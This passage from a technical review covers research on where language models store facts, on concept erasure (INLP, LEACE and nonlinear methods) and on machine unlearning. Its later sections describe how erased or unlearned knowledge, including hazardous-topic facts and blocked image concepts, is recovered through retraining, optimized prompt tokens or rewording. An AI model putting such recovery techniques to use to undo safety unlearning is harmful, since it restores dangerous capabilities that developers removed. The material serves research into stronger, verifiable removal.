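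In the two Qwen-based models, attention seemed most important when Choe and colleagues restored it, but almost irrelevant when they held it corrupted. They attribute this small effect to the other routes that information can take through attention. They then zeroed the output of five consecutive layers at the last subject token and counted how many of the model's 50 highest-ranked words were related to the subject. Removing early attention layers substantially reduced this count in the Qwen-based models. They conclude that early attention contributes more to factual recall than MLP layers do in these models, and that it stores much of the factual information.

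The evidence that early attention matters is reasonably good, but the evidence that it stores facts is weaker. Early attention may instead deliver a clean description of the subject, from which later MLP layers recall the facts. In that case, restoring attention would bring the answer back, and zeroing it would deprive those MLP layers of their input. Holding the MLP layers corrupted would also remove most of the effect, which is what happened. Choe and colleagues found the same pattern with one-token subjects, so attention can't merely be combining the parts of a long name. It could still be carrying the subject's identity, since a position can attend to itself.

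Results from other models are mixed. Across the Qwen family, tracing pointed to both attention and MLP layers, and one DeepSeek model based on Qwen gave inconsistent results. LLaMA-3.2-3B also lost many related words when Choe and colleagues removed early attention. They compared the models' MLP size, number of heads, type of attention and vocabulary size, but none of these explained the differences.

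### What remains of the traced site

The importance of the last subject token has held up best. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) tested LLaDA and Dream, two models that fill in masked words and can read in both directions. Tracing again pointed to early-to-middle MLP layers at the last subject token. Edits also worked best there and became much less effective after the subject. In models that generate text from left to right, this token is the first position that can read the whole name, but that alone probably doesn't explain its role, because every subject token in LLaDA and Dream can read the whole name.

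Dream started from the weights of a Qwen model and might have inherited this arrangement, but LLaDA's developers trained it from scratch. In the original Qwen2.5-7B, Park and Jo likewise found the main effect in MLP layers, with a smaller contribution from early attention. The claim that Qwen models store facts mainly in attention is therefore too simple.

The last token of the subject is not always the most important. Meng and colleagues found that GPT-2 XL relied on "Mitsubishi" rather than "Electric" to locate the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, and mainly on "Madame" to predict where Madame de Montesson died. The layer that the trace points to is even less stable. When Benz and colleagues worded a prompt about the Eiffel Tower's location in three ways, the trace pointed to layers 12, 16 and 20. Two wordings about the Space Needle gave layers 14 and 18. These are only a few examples,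 but if a fact were stored in a single place, rephrasing the prompt should not change the layer.

Park and Jo also found that edits can work well outside the layers with the strongest traces. The rank correlation between average tracing effects and editing success across layers was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, where edits kept working well beyond the layers identified by tracing.

The same study provides some evidence that the traced region is necessary. Zeroing ten neighbouring MLP layers at the last subject token lowered the probability of the right answer most when those layers were in the early-to-middle part of the model, and the pattern across layers closely matched the traces (rank correlations of 0.95 and 0.98). But ten layers are about a third of either model, and zeroing that many can remove several copies of a fact at once. The result is evidence that a broad region usually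 matters for recalling facts, but not that any one layer in it is the only store, or that overwriting a fact there removes every other way of recalling it.

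## Erasing an attribute from internal representations

Unlike model editing, concept erasure usually leaves a model's weights unchanged. It alters the vectors the model computes to prevent a chosen attribute, such as the gender of the person in a biography, from being recovered from them. Developers use it to keep classifiers from relying on the attribute, and interpretability researchers use it as a selective form of ablation to test whether a model uses the attribute. Some methods come with a mathematical guarantee, which ablating a head or layer never provides, that no linear classifier can recover the attribute. However, a transformer's later layers are mostly nonlinear, so the guarantee does not cover them.

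### Linear probes and constant guesses

A linear probe multiplies each entry of a vector x by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant:

score = w · x + b

Training adjusts w and b until the score predicts the attribute as well as possible. If w is zero, the probe's output doesn't depend on x, so its prediction is the same for every input, such as the share of women in the dataset. A representation linearly guards an attribute if no linear probe can predict the attribute better than the best constant prediction.

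To keep new probes from recovering an attribute, an eraser has to delete information from the representation. If it only shrinks an entry to a hundredth of its size, a new probe can compensate by making the corresponding weight a hundred times larger. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) reports tests of such a filter on three models and seven attributes. Newly trained probes had an average balanced accuracy of 89.3 percent both with and without the filter.

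Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which deletes one direction after another. It trains a linear probe and removes the part of every vector that the probe reads:

new x = x − w (w · x) / (w · w)

The old probe's weighted sum is now zero for every input. INLP then trains another probe on what is left, removes its direction too, and repeats this until a new probe does no better than guessing the attribute's most common value.

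The researchers tested INLP on word vectors that they had labelled male or female by their position along the line from "she" to "he". A linear classifier could separate the two groups perfectly because the labels were based on a single direction. INLP reduced the classifier's accuracy to 54.4 percent after ten rounds and 49.3 percent after 35. Removing ten directions based on word pairs such as "mother" and "father" reduced it only to 80.7 percent. The vectors therefore encode gender linearly in many directions that a person would not think to remove.

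### The condition for linear erasure

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, worked out exactly when linear erasure succeeds. Let X be the representation and Z the attribute, coded as 0 or 1. They proved that the following three statements are equivalent:

- No linear probe can beat the best constant guess.
- Both groups have the same average vector.
- Every entry of X has zero covariance with Z.

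The second and third statements are equivalent because

Cov(Xi, Z) = P(Z = 1) × (average of Xi where Z = 1 − overall average of Xi)

The first follows from the second because the usual training losses are convex, meaning the loss at an average score is never higher than the average loss. Replacing every vector with its group's average therefore never raises a linear probe's loss. If both groups have the same average, the probe then receives the same vector for everyone, so it makes a constant guess.

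The guarantee depends on how one measures success. Suppose x is 0 for every man, −1 for two thirds of women and 2 for the other third. Both groups average 0, so x cannot help a linear classifier reduce a convex loss. But classifying everyone below −0.5 as a woman and everyone else as a man is correct for all the men and two thirds of the women, or 83 percent of a balanced sample. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) similarly points out that a linear score can rank one group above the other more often than chance even when their averages are equal.

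Belrose and colleagues then derived the eraser that meets the condition while changing the vectors as little as possible on average. They call it LEACE (least-squares concept erasure):

r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − μ)

Here μ is the average vector and W is a matrix that rescales the data so that its directions are uncorrelated and have equal variance. P keeps only the directions that covary with the attribute after this rescaling, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. For a binary attribute, and a covariance matrix Σ that has an inverse, this simplifies to

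r(x) = x − c × [cᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)] / [cᵀ Σ⁻¹ c]

where c is the vector of covariances between X and Z. To check the formula, take the covariance of r(X) with Z. The first term gives c and the second gives c × (cᵀ Σ⁻¹ c) / (cᵀ Σ⁻¹ c), which is also c, so the difference is zero.

LEACE removes only one direction for a binary attribute. INLP has to remove more because a probe's weights do not usually point along the difference between the group averages, so each round leaves part of that difference behind. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) found that removing this difference with a single projection hid gender about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed other word relationships less.

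### Removing grammar from BERT

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used INLP to find out which grammatical properties BERT relies on. BERT is a transformer that predicts hidden words from the words on both sides. After removing a property from the last layer, they measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

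| Property | Directions removed | Accuracy, intact | Random directions removed | Property removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed part of speech | 675 | 57.0% | 24.7% | 6.0% |
| Broad part of speech | 240 | 57.0% | 54.6% | 33.3% |
| Names of people, places etc. | 95 | 57.7% | 56.9% | 48.4% |
| Start of a phrase | 35 | 57.7% | 57.5% | 56.9% |
| End of a phrase | 52 | 57.7% | 57.3% | 56.2% |

Removing the broad part of speech (noun, verb and so on) did far more damage than removing random directions, especially for small grammatical words. Accuracy on determiners such as "the" fell from 82 to 17 percent, while accuracy on nouns fell only from 43 to 34 percent. Removing phrase boundaries did little damage, although a probe could detect the start of a phrase with 86 percent accuracy, compared with 59 percent for always giving the more common answer. A probe can therefore decode information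 that the model barely uses, at least after that layer.

The random control matches the number of directions INLP removes but not how much of the representation they contain, and directions that predict grammar probably contain more than random ones. Elazar and colleagues therefore also gave the correct part of speech back to the model and retrained its prediction layer. Accuracy rose to 66 percent, above the original 57 percent. But the labels gave the part of speech of the hidden word itself, which the intact model had to infer from context. The result shows that the labels can make up for the loss, but INLP may still have removed other information.

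The choice of erasure method can also change the conclusion. Belrose and colleagues repeated a version of the experiment with visible words, erasing part of speech from one layer at a time. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions and still left some linear information, while LEACE removed 17 and left none. INLP did the most damage in layer 6, whereas LEACE had only a mild effect before layer 8 and its largest in layer 11. Anyone relying on INLP alone would have been wrong about where in the network the model uses this information.

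### Scrubbing every layer

Erasing an attribute in one layer allows later layers to write it again. Belrose and colleagues therefore developed concept scrubbing, which applies LEACE to the input of every layer. They calculated the erasers in order, because each erasure changes the vectors that the next layer receives. They then removed the part of speech from LLaMA and Pythia models and measured the prediction loss in bits per byte of text, where lower is better:

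| Model | No erasure | Random directions | Part of speech | Word frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA-30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 2.90 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 2.66 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 2.66 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 2.66 |

Blocking linear access everywhere did severe damage, while random erasure did almost none, so these models clearly depend on the directions that LEACE removed. But missing grammar alone can't explain some of the results. Pythia-12B did worse than a predictor based only on word frequencies, so the erasure must have disrupted other processing too. An older eraser that doesn't account for correlations between features did even more damage, raising the loss of LLaMA-7B to 3.24.

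Speech models show the same problem. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) describes using LEACE to erase the text of what a speaker said from two language models that accept audio. Accuracy fell to between 0 and 0.3 percent on every task, while random erasure lowered one model's accuracy by only 4.0 percent on news topics and 1.5 percent on sentiment. The models clearly depended on the text. But guessing between positive and negative would score much higher than 0 percent, so the models had probably stopped giving usable answers.

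### An attribute with zero covariance

The opposite failure occurs when LEACE changes nothing and the attribute remains fully readable. Suppose a representation has two independent entries, x1 and x2, each symmetric around zero, and the attribute is the sign of their product. In the simplest case, both entries are either 1 or −1 with equal probability:

| x1 | x2 | Attribute | Nonlinear score |
|---|---|---|---|
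| 1 | 1 | + | 2 |
| −1 | −1 | + | 2 |
| 1 | −1 | − | −2 |
| −1 | 1 | − | −2 |

Both entries, x1 and x2, average 0 whether the attribute is positive or negative, so their covariance with it is zero. The same holds for other symmetric distributions. Multiplying x1 by the attribute gives the size of x1 times the sign of x2. These two factors are independent and the sign of x2 averages 0, so their product also averages 0. LEACE therefore has nothing to subtract.

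The last column is the score

abs(x1 + x2) − abs(x1 − x2)

which is positive exactly when x1 and x2 have the same sign. A neuron that outputs max(0, t) can compute half of an absolute value, so four such neurons in an MLP layer recover the attribute without error. Once the layer has written the score into the residual stream, even a linear probe can read it.

This can easily happen with real attributes. Let x2 be 1 for surgeons and −1 for nurses, and let x1 be 1 for female surgeons and male nurses and −1 for everyone else. With equal numbers in each group, x1 alone doesn't help predict gender, but x1 and profession together determine it. Ravfogel and colleagues warned that gender can be guarded in a dataset as a whole but not among the nurses in it. To reduce the problem, they trained each INLP probe on people from a single, randomly chosen profession.

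Such leaks may explain a result from the biographies. Belrose and colleagues measured how differently a classifier recognized men and women of the same profession. LEACE reduced this gap from 0.198 to 0.084, but the gap rose to 0.158 when they retrained the linear classifier on the erased vectors.

Nonlinear networks can also recover attributes from real representations. After INLP reduced the accuracy of linear classifiers on the gendered words to chance, a network with one hidden layer still identified gender 85.0 percent of the time. Another kind of nonlinear classifier did no better than chance on the same vectors. A classifier's failure to recover an attribute is therefore weak evidence that the attribute is gone, even if the classifier is nonlinear.

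### The cost of nonlinear erasure

Even if products such as x1 × x2 were added to the representation before linear erasure, an attribute given by the sign of x1 × x2 × x3 would still escape. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) likewise argue in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* that earlier methods that erase linearly in a richer space protect only against linear readers of that space. In their tests, nonlinear readers scored 8 to 14 percentage points above chance even after the most effective earlier method for each dataset.

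Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, try to match the groups' whole distributions instead of only their averages. Their method, LEOPARD, searches for a set of dimensions in which the groups look alike and discards the rest. They applied it to BERT's 768-dimensional vectors for biographies, then trained nonlinear classifiers on the result:

| Representation | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
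|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| 150 dimensions kept | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| 50 dimensions kept | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| Most common answer | 53.5% | 33.5% |

LEOPARD removed nearly all the gender information from the vectors, but it also removed much of their information about professions. Some loss can be unavoidable. Suppose a dataset contains equal numbers of nurses and surgeons, and 90 percent of the nurses but only 10 percent of the surgeons are women. If a representation contains no information about gender, any classifier that uses it has to predict "nurse" equally often for men and women, so it can be right at most 60 percent of the time.

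In the actual biographies, occupation predicts gender much less well, so the loss should be smaller. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, reduced it considerably. They train an encoder to turn each vector into an erased version z, and a decoder to rebuild the original from z and the person's gender:

loss = reconstruction error + λ × dependence between z and gender

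Since the decoder receives the gender separately, the representation z doesn't need to contain it. When gender was predicted with about 56 percent accuracy, this method kept profession accuracy at about 74 percent, compared with 56 to 61 percent for Obliviator, by Akbari and colleagues.

Simai and colleagues also prove that if the reconstruction is perfect and z is fully independent of gender, z keeps everything except gender, and no reader of any kind can recover gender from it. This guarantee is stronger than LEACE's, but it assumes that everything else in the representation is independent of gender, which is not true of occupations. Training is also not guaranteed to achieve perfect reconstruction or full independence. After the method was applied to vectors from a LLaMA model, profession could be predicted with 81 percent accuracy, but gender could still be predicted with about 63 percent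 accuracy.

The amount of other information lost also depends on the model. When Akbari and colleagues used vectors from a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and gave Obliviator the professions to preserve, it erased gender with only a mild loss of profession information. They conclude that the loss partly reflects how a model entangles the two attributes. Belrose and colleagues were more pessimistic in 2023, conjecturing that blocking every nonlinear reader without destroying the representation is infeasible in general, because a representation could in principle contain an attribute in encrypted form.

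### How an erased attribute returns

The tests of nonlinear erasure used one fixed vector per text, but in a running transformer, erasing an attribute at one layer and position leaves its other sources intact. In the prompt about Paul's move, for example, attention in the next layer can copy the information about France back to the last position, either from the place names or from a relay position. Even erasing at every position can leave the attribute in a nonlinear form that the next MLP layer makes linear again. Correlated attributes can also substitute for the erased one, as occupation can for gender, to the extent that they predict it.

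Elazar and colleagues removed words' broad part of speech from one layer of BERT, then trained new probes on the later layers to test whether those layers recovered it. With all words visible, removal from any of the first seven layers lowered the later probes' accuracy by only 6 to 13 percentage points, compared with 17 to 46 points for the upper layers. The smaller drop may be partly because a visible word largely reveals its own part of speech, so the model can work it out again if enough layers remain. Elazar and colleagues also left the markers at the beginning and end of the text untouched, which gave later layers another possible source of the information.

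Recovery was much worse when the words were hidden. After removal from the second layer, later probes reached 33 to 42 percent accuracy, compared with 32 percent for always guessing the most common class. Elazar and colleagues do not explain the difference. INLP removes so many dimensions that it may have damaged both the property and the model's ability to reconstruct it.

LEACE avoids most of that damage, but the erased information can become linearly readable again almost immediately. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) reports erasing a measure of an object's spatial extent from a model's representations after the first block. Before the erasure, a linear probe explained 90 percent of the variance in this measure, and afterwards practically none. After the attention layer of the next block, a new probe explained 90.9 percent, compared with 91.2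 percent in the intact model. Later layers can use only what they receive, so the information must have survived the erasure in a form or place the linear probe did not cover. The study does not establish whether the model rebuilt the same representation or formed a different one, or whether the model's output depends on that representation.

*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) reports how deleting concept directions affected the answers of Ouro, a transformer that passes its input through the same layers several times. Deleting the direction for a single concept during the second pass left all 42 test answers intact, but deleting ten directions left only 6 intact. The model could apparently restore one missing direction from related ones, but not all ten.

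A model can also recover erased information too late to use it. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026) reports that an internal component erased at the eighth layer regrew to about 99 percent of its original size by the final layer. The component is a specially defined difference between several paths through the network, so the figure may not apply to ordinary attributes. In related experiments, intervening on the component still harmed the output because the effects spread before it had fully regrown. Finding an attribute again in the last layer therefore doesn't show that the model recovered it in time to use it.

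### Erased concepts in image generators

Developers also use concept erasure to stop image generators from producing a particular object or artist's style. Most of these methods change the weights, so they resemble the removal of knowledge from language models. The generators are often not pure transformers. Stable Diffusion 1.4, a common test model, starts from random noise and removes it in steps with a U-Net, a network that combines attention with convolutions, which process neighbouring parts of an image together. The prompt influences the image through cross-attention layers. An erasure method can therefore block the path from the prompt to the concept while the rest of the network keeps the ability to draw it.

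*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) tests seven erasure methods on ten objects and three artistic styles. UCE and ESD-x change only the cross-attention layers, while ESD-u fine-tunes the U-Net. RECE repeatedly removes prompt representations that bring the concept back, and STEREO combines a search for such prompts with fine-tuning. Gradient ascent trains the model to make the concept less likely. The task vector method trains the model to make the concept more likely, then moves the weights in the opposite direction.

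The researchers first used ordinary prompts. They then optimized an artificial word to produce the concept, a technique called textual inversion. In another test, the original model performed the first 10 of 50 denoising steps and the erased model completed the image. The table gives the percentage of images in which a classifier recognized the concept:

| Method | Ordinary prompt | Optimized word | Completed image | Unrelated concepts |
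|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 62.1 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 54.8 | 71.3 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 45.4 | 71.7 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 36.9 | 70.4 |
| Task vector | 2.2 | 6.2 | 6.1 | 60.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 21.2 | 52.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 3.2 | 52.2 |

With ordinary prompts, all seven methods seem to work. The optimized word shows that UCE, ESD-x and RECE mostly blocked the usual route to the concept. The completed images are slightly weaker evidence because the original model had already drawn part of the concept, but they reveal a weakness in STEREO that the optimized word did not.

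Gradient ascent and the task vector method resisted both tests best, and Lu and colleagues suggest that they come closer to destroying the concept. But these methods and STEREO also did the most damage to unrelated concepts. A generator that draws everything less well will also fail to draw the erased concept, so general damage may explain part of their apparent success. When the researchers added noise between denoising steps and kept the best of several attempts, the concept still reappeared in 11 percent of images from the task vector model and 2.7 percent from the gradient ascent model.

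Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, tested UCE and ESD by changing the weights again after erasure. They point out that these methods suppress a concept only for a limited set of prompts and don't directly restrict what the model produces with other prompts or slightly different weights. In one test, they fine-tuned the erased model on a few pictures of the concept, paired with a rare word. In another, they reversed ESD's training objective. The concepts often returned in good quality after little training.

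Liu and Zhang conclude that the erased models had suppressed the concepts without losing them. The test with pictures does not establish this by itself, because its fine-tuning method, DreamBooth, was designed to teach generators things they have never seen. A comparison with a generator that had never learned the concept would show how much of the recovery was new learning. Whether the concept was suppressed or lost may matter less in practice, since anyone with access to the weights can bring it back either way. To help erasure survive such fine-tuning, *Erased but Recoverable* (2026) proposes directing it into attention heads chosen for their stability.

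## Unlearning and the return of removed knowledge

Machine unlearning changes a trained model's weights so that it no longer has certain knowledge or abilities. Developers want to use it to remove private data, copyrighted books and knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. When a model stops giving an answer after unlearning, one might draw one of three increasingly strong conclusions: that it no longer gives the answer to the questions tested, that it can no longer reach the answer by its usual route, or that its weights no longer contain the answer.

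In *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried to remove real-world concepts, such as famous faces and landmarks, from the vision-language model LLaVA-1.5-7B, using an unlearning method called RMU. On one type of question, accuracy fell from 75 to 5 percent when a picture showed the concept, but only from 80 to 74 percent when the question named it in words. RMU had blocked access to the knowledge through pictures but left most of the knowledge in place.

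Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal from the weights precisely. Take a question that nobody could settle by guessing, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Let Y be the right answer, θ the trained weights and U the unlearning method. The method has removed the answer if

I(U(θ), Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, the amount that seeing the unlearned weights reveals about Y. If the right answer had been 1949 instead of 1948, the unlearned weights should have come out the same, apart from random variation in training. This is a demanding standard. A method that teaches the model to avoid "1948" fails it, because the weights then depend on which year the model has learned to avoid.

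### The main methods and the ideal result

*K-Bench* (2026) distinguishes methods that change the weights from methods that leave them alone and intervene while the model runs, for instance by altering its input or its activations. The second kind may hide an answer but can't remove it from the weights. The weight-based methods mostly work in one of these ways:

- Gradient ascent makes the unwanted text less likely, as it does for unwanted images in image generators. On its own it tends to damage the whole model, so a common variant, gradient difference, also trains on text the model should retain.
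- Negative preference optimization (NPO) treats unwanted answers as examples of what not to produce, while keeping the model close to its original state.
- The task vector method, also familiar from image generators, reverses the effect of further training on the unwanted text.
- RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) pushes the activations that unwanted text produces towards a random direction and tries to preserve the activations for other text.

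Unlearning ideally produces a model that behaves like one trained from scratch without the unwanted data. Retraining a large model for every deletion request is too expensive, so researchers use retrained models mainly as a reference in small experiments. Even a retrained model may answer some questions about the removed data correctly, by guessing or by inferring the answer from what it learned from the remaining data.

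*Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) measured which words in a question contributed most to a model's answer before and after unlearning with the weight-based methods. On questions about news articles, averaged over six methods, the models relied on much the same words as before in 70 percent of the cases where they still answered correctly, but in only 35 percent of the cases where they no longer did.

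Zhang and colleagues then recovered an average of 51 percent of the lost answers about the news, and 31 percent of those about the Harry Potter books, by changing only the prompts. They tried several versions of each prompt, so some of the recovered answers may be lucky guesses. The information behind the other recovered answers must still have been in the weights, which were the same in both tests.

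### Retraining on some facts and testing others

A model may still contain an unlearned fact even if no tested prompt recovers it, because another prompt might. Deeb and Roger therefore introduced a test that retrains the model. They unlearn a set of facts, split it at random into two groups, T and V, then retrain the model on T and measure its accuracy on V. If unlearning trained the model to suppress such facts in general, retraining on T should reverse the suppression and bring back the answers in V too.

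The test works only if the facts in T are independent of those in V. If T contains the year a war began and V contains the year of its first battle, retraining on T would improve answers to V even in a model that had never been trained on either date. If nothing in T helps with V, the right answers to V must come from information that was already in the weights.

Deeb and Roger used three sets of facts that Llama 3 8B had learned in pretraining: the years of twentieth-century events, questions from unrelated school and university subjects, and questions on hazardous topics from which they had removed overlapping items. In each, T had 628 facts and V had 157. They unlearned the facts as plain text and tested them as multiple-choice questions, with gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers as the methods. They tuned each method so that accuracy on knowledge the model should keep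 fell by no more than 5 percent. Their measure was

recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy on V of the original model after the same retraining

For all three methods, the recovery rate on pretrained facts was at least 88 percent. This rate doesn't correct for guessing, which gives the right answer a quarter of the time when there are four choices. If the original model scored 80 percent, a recovery rate of 88 percent would mean a score of about 70 percent, and even a model with no knowledge left would have a recovery rate of 31 percent. Counting only accuracy above the guessing level, the unlearned model would still have recovered 83 percent of the knowledge.

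Stronger unlearning didn't prevent the knowledge from returning. Deeb and Roger increased the strength of RMU until accuracy on the knowledge the model was meant to keep had fallen to 25 percent, and retraining still restored much of the model's accuracy on the years of events. They also recovered the facts from a model whose developers had trained it to resist fine-tuning.

Another experiment tested whether unlearning removes knowledge or only blocks a route to it. The researchers invented names and birthdays and trained only the first half of the model's layers on them, until the model was 98 percent accurate. They then froze those layers and applied unlearning of the birthdays only to the second half. Accuracy fell to 35 percent, although the weights trained on the birthdays had not changed. Retraining on some of the birthdays raised accuracy on the others to 83 percent.

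A high recovery rate is therefore strong evidence that the weights still contain the facts. A low rate is weaker evidence that the facts are gone because, as Deeb and Roger point out, a method could hide each fact in a different part of the network, and retraining on T might then do nothing to uncover V.

### Facts learned in pretraining and facts added later

Deeb and Roger taught the model invented birthdays in all its layers and then tried to unlearn them. The recovery rate stayed high for RMU but was below 35 percent for the other two methods, close to chance. In *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM*, Roger explains that an earlier version of the experiment had recovered the birthdays, but the dataset listed some names twice with different dates. After the researchers corrected this, gradient difference seemed to have really removed the information.

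One commenter on Roger's post suggests that the model memorizes each random birthday separately, so retraining on some can't affect the rest. Roger finds this plausible but replies that the exact years of historical events are also largely unrelated, and the model did recover those. The other explanation is that fine-tuning changes a model superficially and is easy to reverse.

Chew and colleagues found a similar difference in two vision-language models. Accuracy on faces and landmarks added by fine-tuning collapsed within the first round of unlearning, while accuracy on real ones fell much more slowly. They also point out that added knowledge can always be removed perfectly by restoring the weights from before fine-tuning. No such earlier weights exist for pretrained knowledge, and they prove that, under certain assumptions, a model cannot forget it without losing some other knowledge.

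Many unlearning tests use invented facts because experimenters can control them. A good result on such a test may be only weak evidence that a method works on knowledge from pretraining, which is what developers usually want to remove.

### Reading the change in a small network

Nobody can look up whether a language model's weights contain a fact, so Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) used two-layer networks trained to recognize logical clauses in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*. A network might have to answer yes if inputs 6, 10, 11 and 15 are all on, or if all the inputs in some other group are on. Certain neurons develop large positive weights on a clause's inputs, so a person can read the clauses off the weights.

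Kodama and colleagues erased chosen clauses from networks, varying the number erased. They tuned each erasure method on a network with one clause to erase, until the network never recognized that clause but still recognized the others. Then they retrained the networks for up to 60 epochs (passes through the data) and recorded when they again recognized the erased clauses at least 80 percent of the time. The table gives the median number of epochs this took, with the share of networks that never reached 80 percent in brackets.

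| Erasure method | Retrained on the erased clauses | Retrained on all clauses | Retrained on other clauses only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 7 (0%) | 9 (0%) | 37 (54%) |
| Task vector | 10 (0%) | 10 (0%) | 14 (17%) |
| Distillation | 17 (0%) | – (100%) | – (100%) |

After unlearning by gradient ascent or the task vector method, the weights that encoded an erased clause pointed in almost exactly the same direction as before. The clause was still encoded, but a small change had stopped the network from recognizing it. Many networks recognized the clause again after retraining on data that contained no examples of it.

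Distillation trains a new network to imitate the old one on data without the unwanted clauses, so it is close to the ideal of training from scratch. The new network's weights did not resemble the old encoding, and the erased clauses never returned unless the researchers retaught them directly.

To find out how other clauses could bring back the erased ones, Kodama and colleagues compared two changes in each neuron's weights on a clause. One, d0, is the difference between the original and the erased network. The other, df, is the change during retraining. They calculated

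parallel fraction = length of the part of df that lies along d0 / length of df

A value of 1 means that retraining moved the weights entirely along the line of the erasure. When the erasure used task vectors, the average was between 0.96 and 1.00 after retraining on unrelated clauses. Random drift in the weights of a four-input clause would average about 0.4, so the retraining largely reversed the erasure.

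However, this fraction could be near 1 even if the training had no link to the particular clause that was erased. The inputs of a clause play interchangeable roles, so erasure may lower all their weights together, and almost any useful training may raise them together.

It isn't clear how far this extends to language models. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on a few related samples fully restored unlearned knowledge, but fine-tuning on unrelated samples did not. It can be hard to tell which samples count as related.

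### Shared wording

Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, argue that similar wording matters more than a similar topic. They used a version of Llama-2-7B that had learned 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors, and unlearned everything about ten of them. The test was whether the model could again give these authors' full names when asked who was born in a certain place on a certain date. Before the test, they retrained the model on one of two sets:

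- other questions about the same authors, such as where a named author was born
- questions that asked for full names in the same wording, but about different authors

After 50 steps of gradient ascent, retraining on the questions about the same authors recovered none of the names the model was supposed to have forgotten, even though those questions could contain the names. Retraining on the similarly worded questions about other people soon brought the names back.

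Yoon and colleagues trace this to what the model had unlearned. They divided each answer into its standard phrasing ("The full name of the author is") and the name itself. During unlearning, the probability of the phrasing fell faster than that of the name. All the unwanted answers shared that phrasing, so suppressing it was an easy way to make them all less likely. Similarly worded questions restored the phrasing, and the model then produced the names again.

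They then paraphrased the unwanted questions in many ways before unlearning. This suppressed the phrasing and the names about equally, and after 50 steps of unlearning, the names no longer came back. The model also retained more information about the other authors. But the retraining questions kept the original wording, which no longer matched most of what the model had unlearned. Retraining on questions as varied as the paraphrases would be a harder test.

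Restored wording probably can't fully explain why unlearned facts return. Deeb and Roger unlearned plain statements and retrained on multiple-choice questions, so their retraining did not restore the phrasing that unlearning had suppressed, yet the facts returned. The model also learned about the invented authors through fine-tuning, and knowledge added that way may behave differently from knowledge learned in pretraining.

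### Removing a concept from MLP layers and embeddings

If ordinary unlearning leaves the knowledge in the weights, a natural response is to find the weights that contain it and edit them directly. Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025), in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, do this in the MLP layers. The output of an MLP layer is a weighted sum of fixed vectors, one per neuron:

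output = a1 × v1 + a2 × v2 + … + an × vn

The weights a depend on the input, and the vectors v are part of the model. PISCES uses a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to split vectors into features that people can interpret. It identifies features that make words related to the concept more likely, such as "Hogwarts" for Harry Potter. It then finds the vectors v that contain these features strongly, reverses the features' sign and puts the edited vectors back into the model.

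Gur-Arieh and colleagues erased eleven concepts from two models, then retrained the models on text about each concept, leaving out passages that contained answers to the test questions. The table gives accuracy on open-ended questions as a percentage of the intact model's accuracy. ELM trains a small set of added weights to change the model's outputs, and MEMIT spreads its edits over several layers.

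| Method | Gemma-2-2B, erased | Gemma-2-2B, retrained | Llama-3.1-8B, erased | Llama-3.1-8B, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELM | 15 | 85 | 21 | 103 |
| RMU | 22 | 79 | 8 | 93 |
| MEMIT | 16 | 52 | 25 | 101 |
| PISCES | 14 | 52 | 8 | 65 |

On Llama, RMU and PISCES appear to remove knowledge equally well, but retraining restores nearly all of it after RMU and about two thirds after PISCES. On Gemma, MEMIT resists retraining as well as PISCES does, but it also cuts the model's score on a general knowledge test to 57 percent of its original value, so the resistance may come from general damage to the model.

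PISCES edits only MLP layers, and only features that the autoencoder has found. Gur-Arieh and colleagues say that knowledge may also remain in attention heads. In *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026), Suslik, Shafran and Geva suggest that it may remain in the token embeddings too, which are the vectors that the model looks up for each token before the first layer.

Their method, EMBER, breaks the embeddings down into directions that small groups of tokens share. It selects the directions that belong mainly to tokens related to the concept and subtracts them:

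new e = e − δ × (sum of the concept-related parts of e)

Here e is a token's embedding and δ sets the strength of the edit. EMBER changed at most 174 tokens per concept. Suslik and colleagues combined it with methods that target the MLP layers, erased 18 concepts and retrained the models on a small amount of text about each. This table gives the percentage of multiple-choice questions answered correctly. Guessing would score 25, and the intact models scored 73 (Gemma) and 84 (Llama). CRISP fine-tunes the model to suppress concept-related features.

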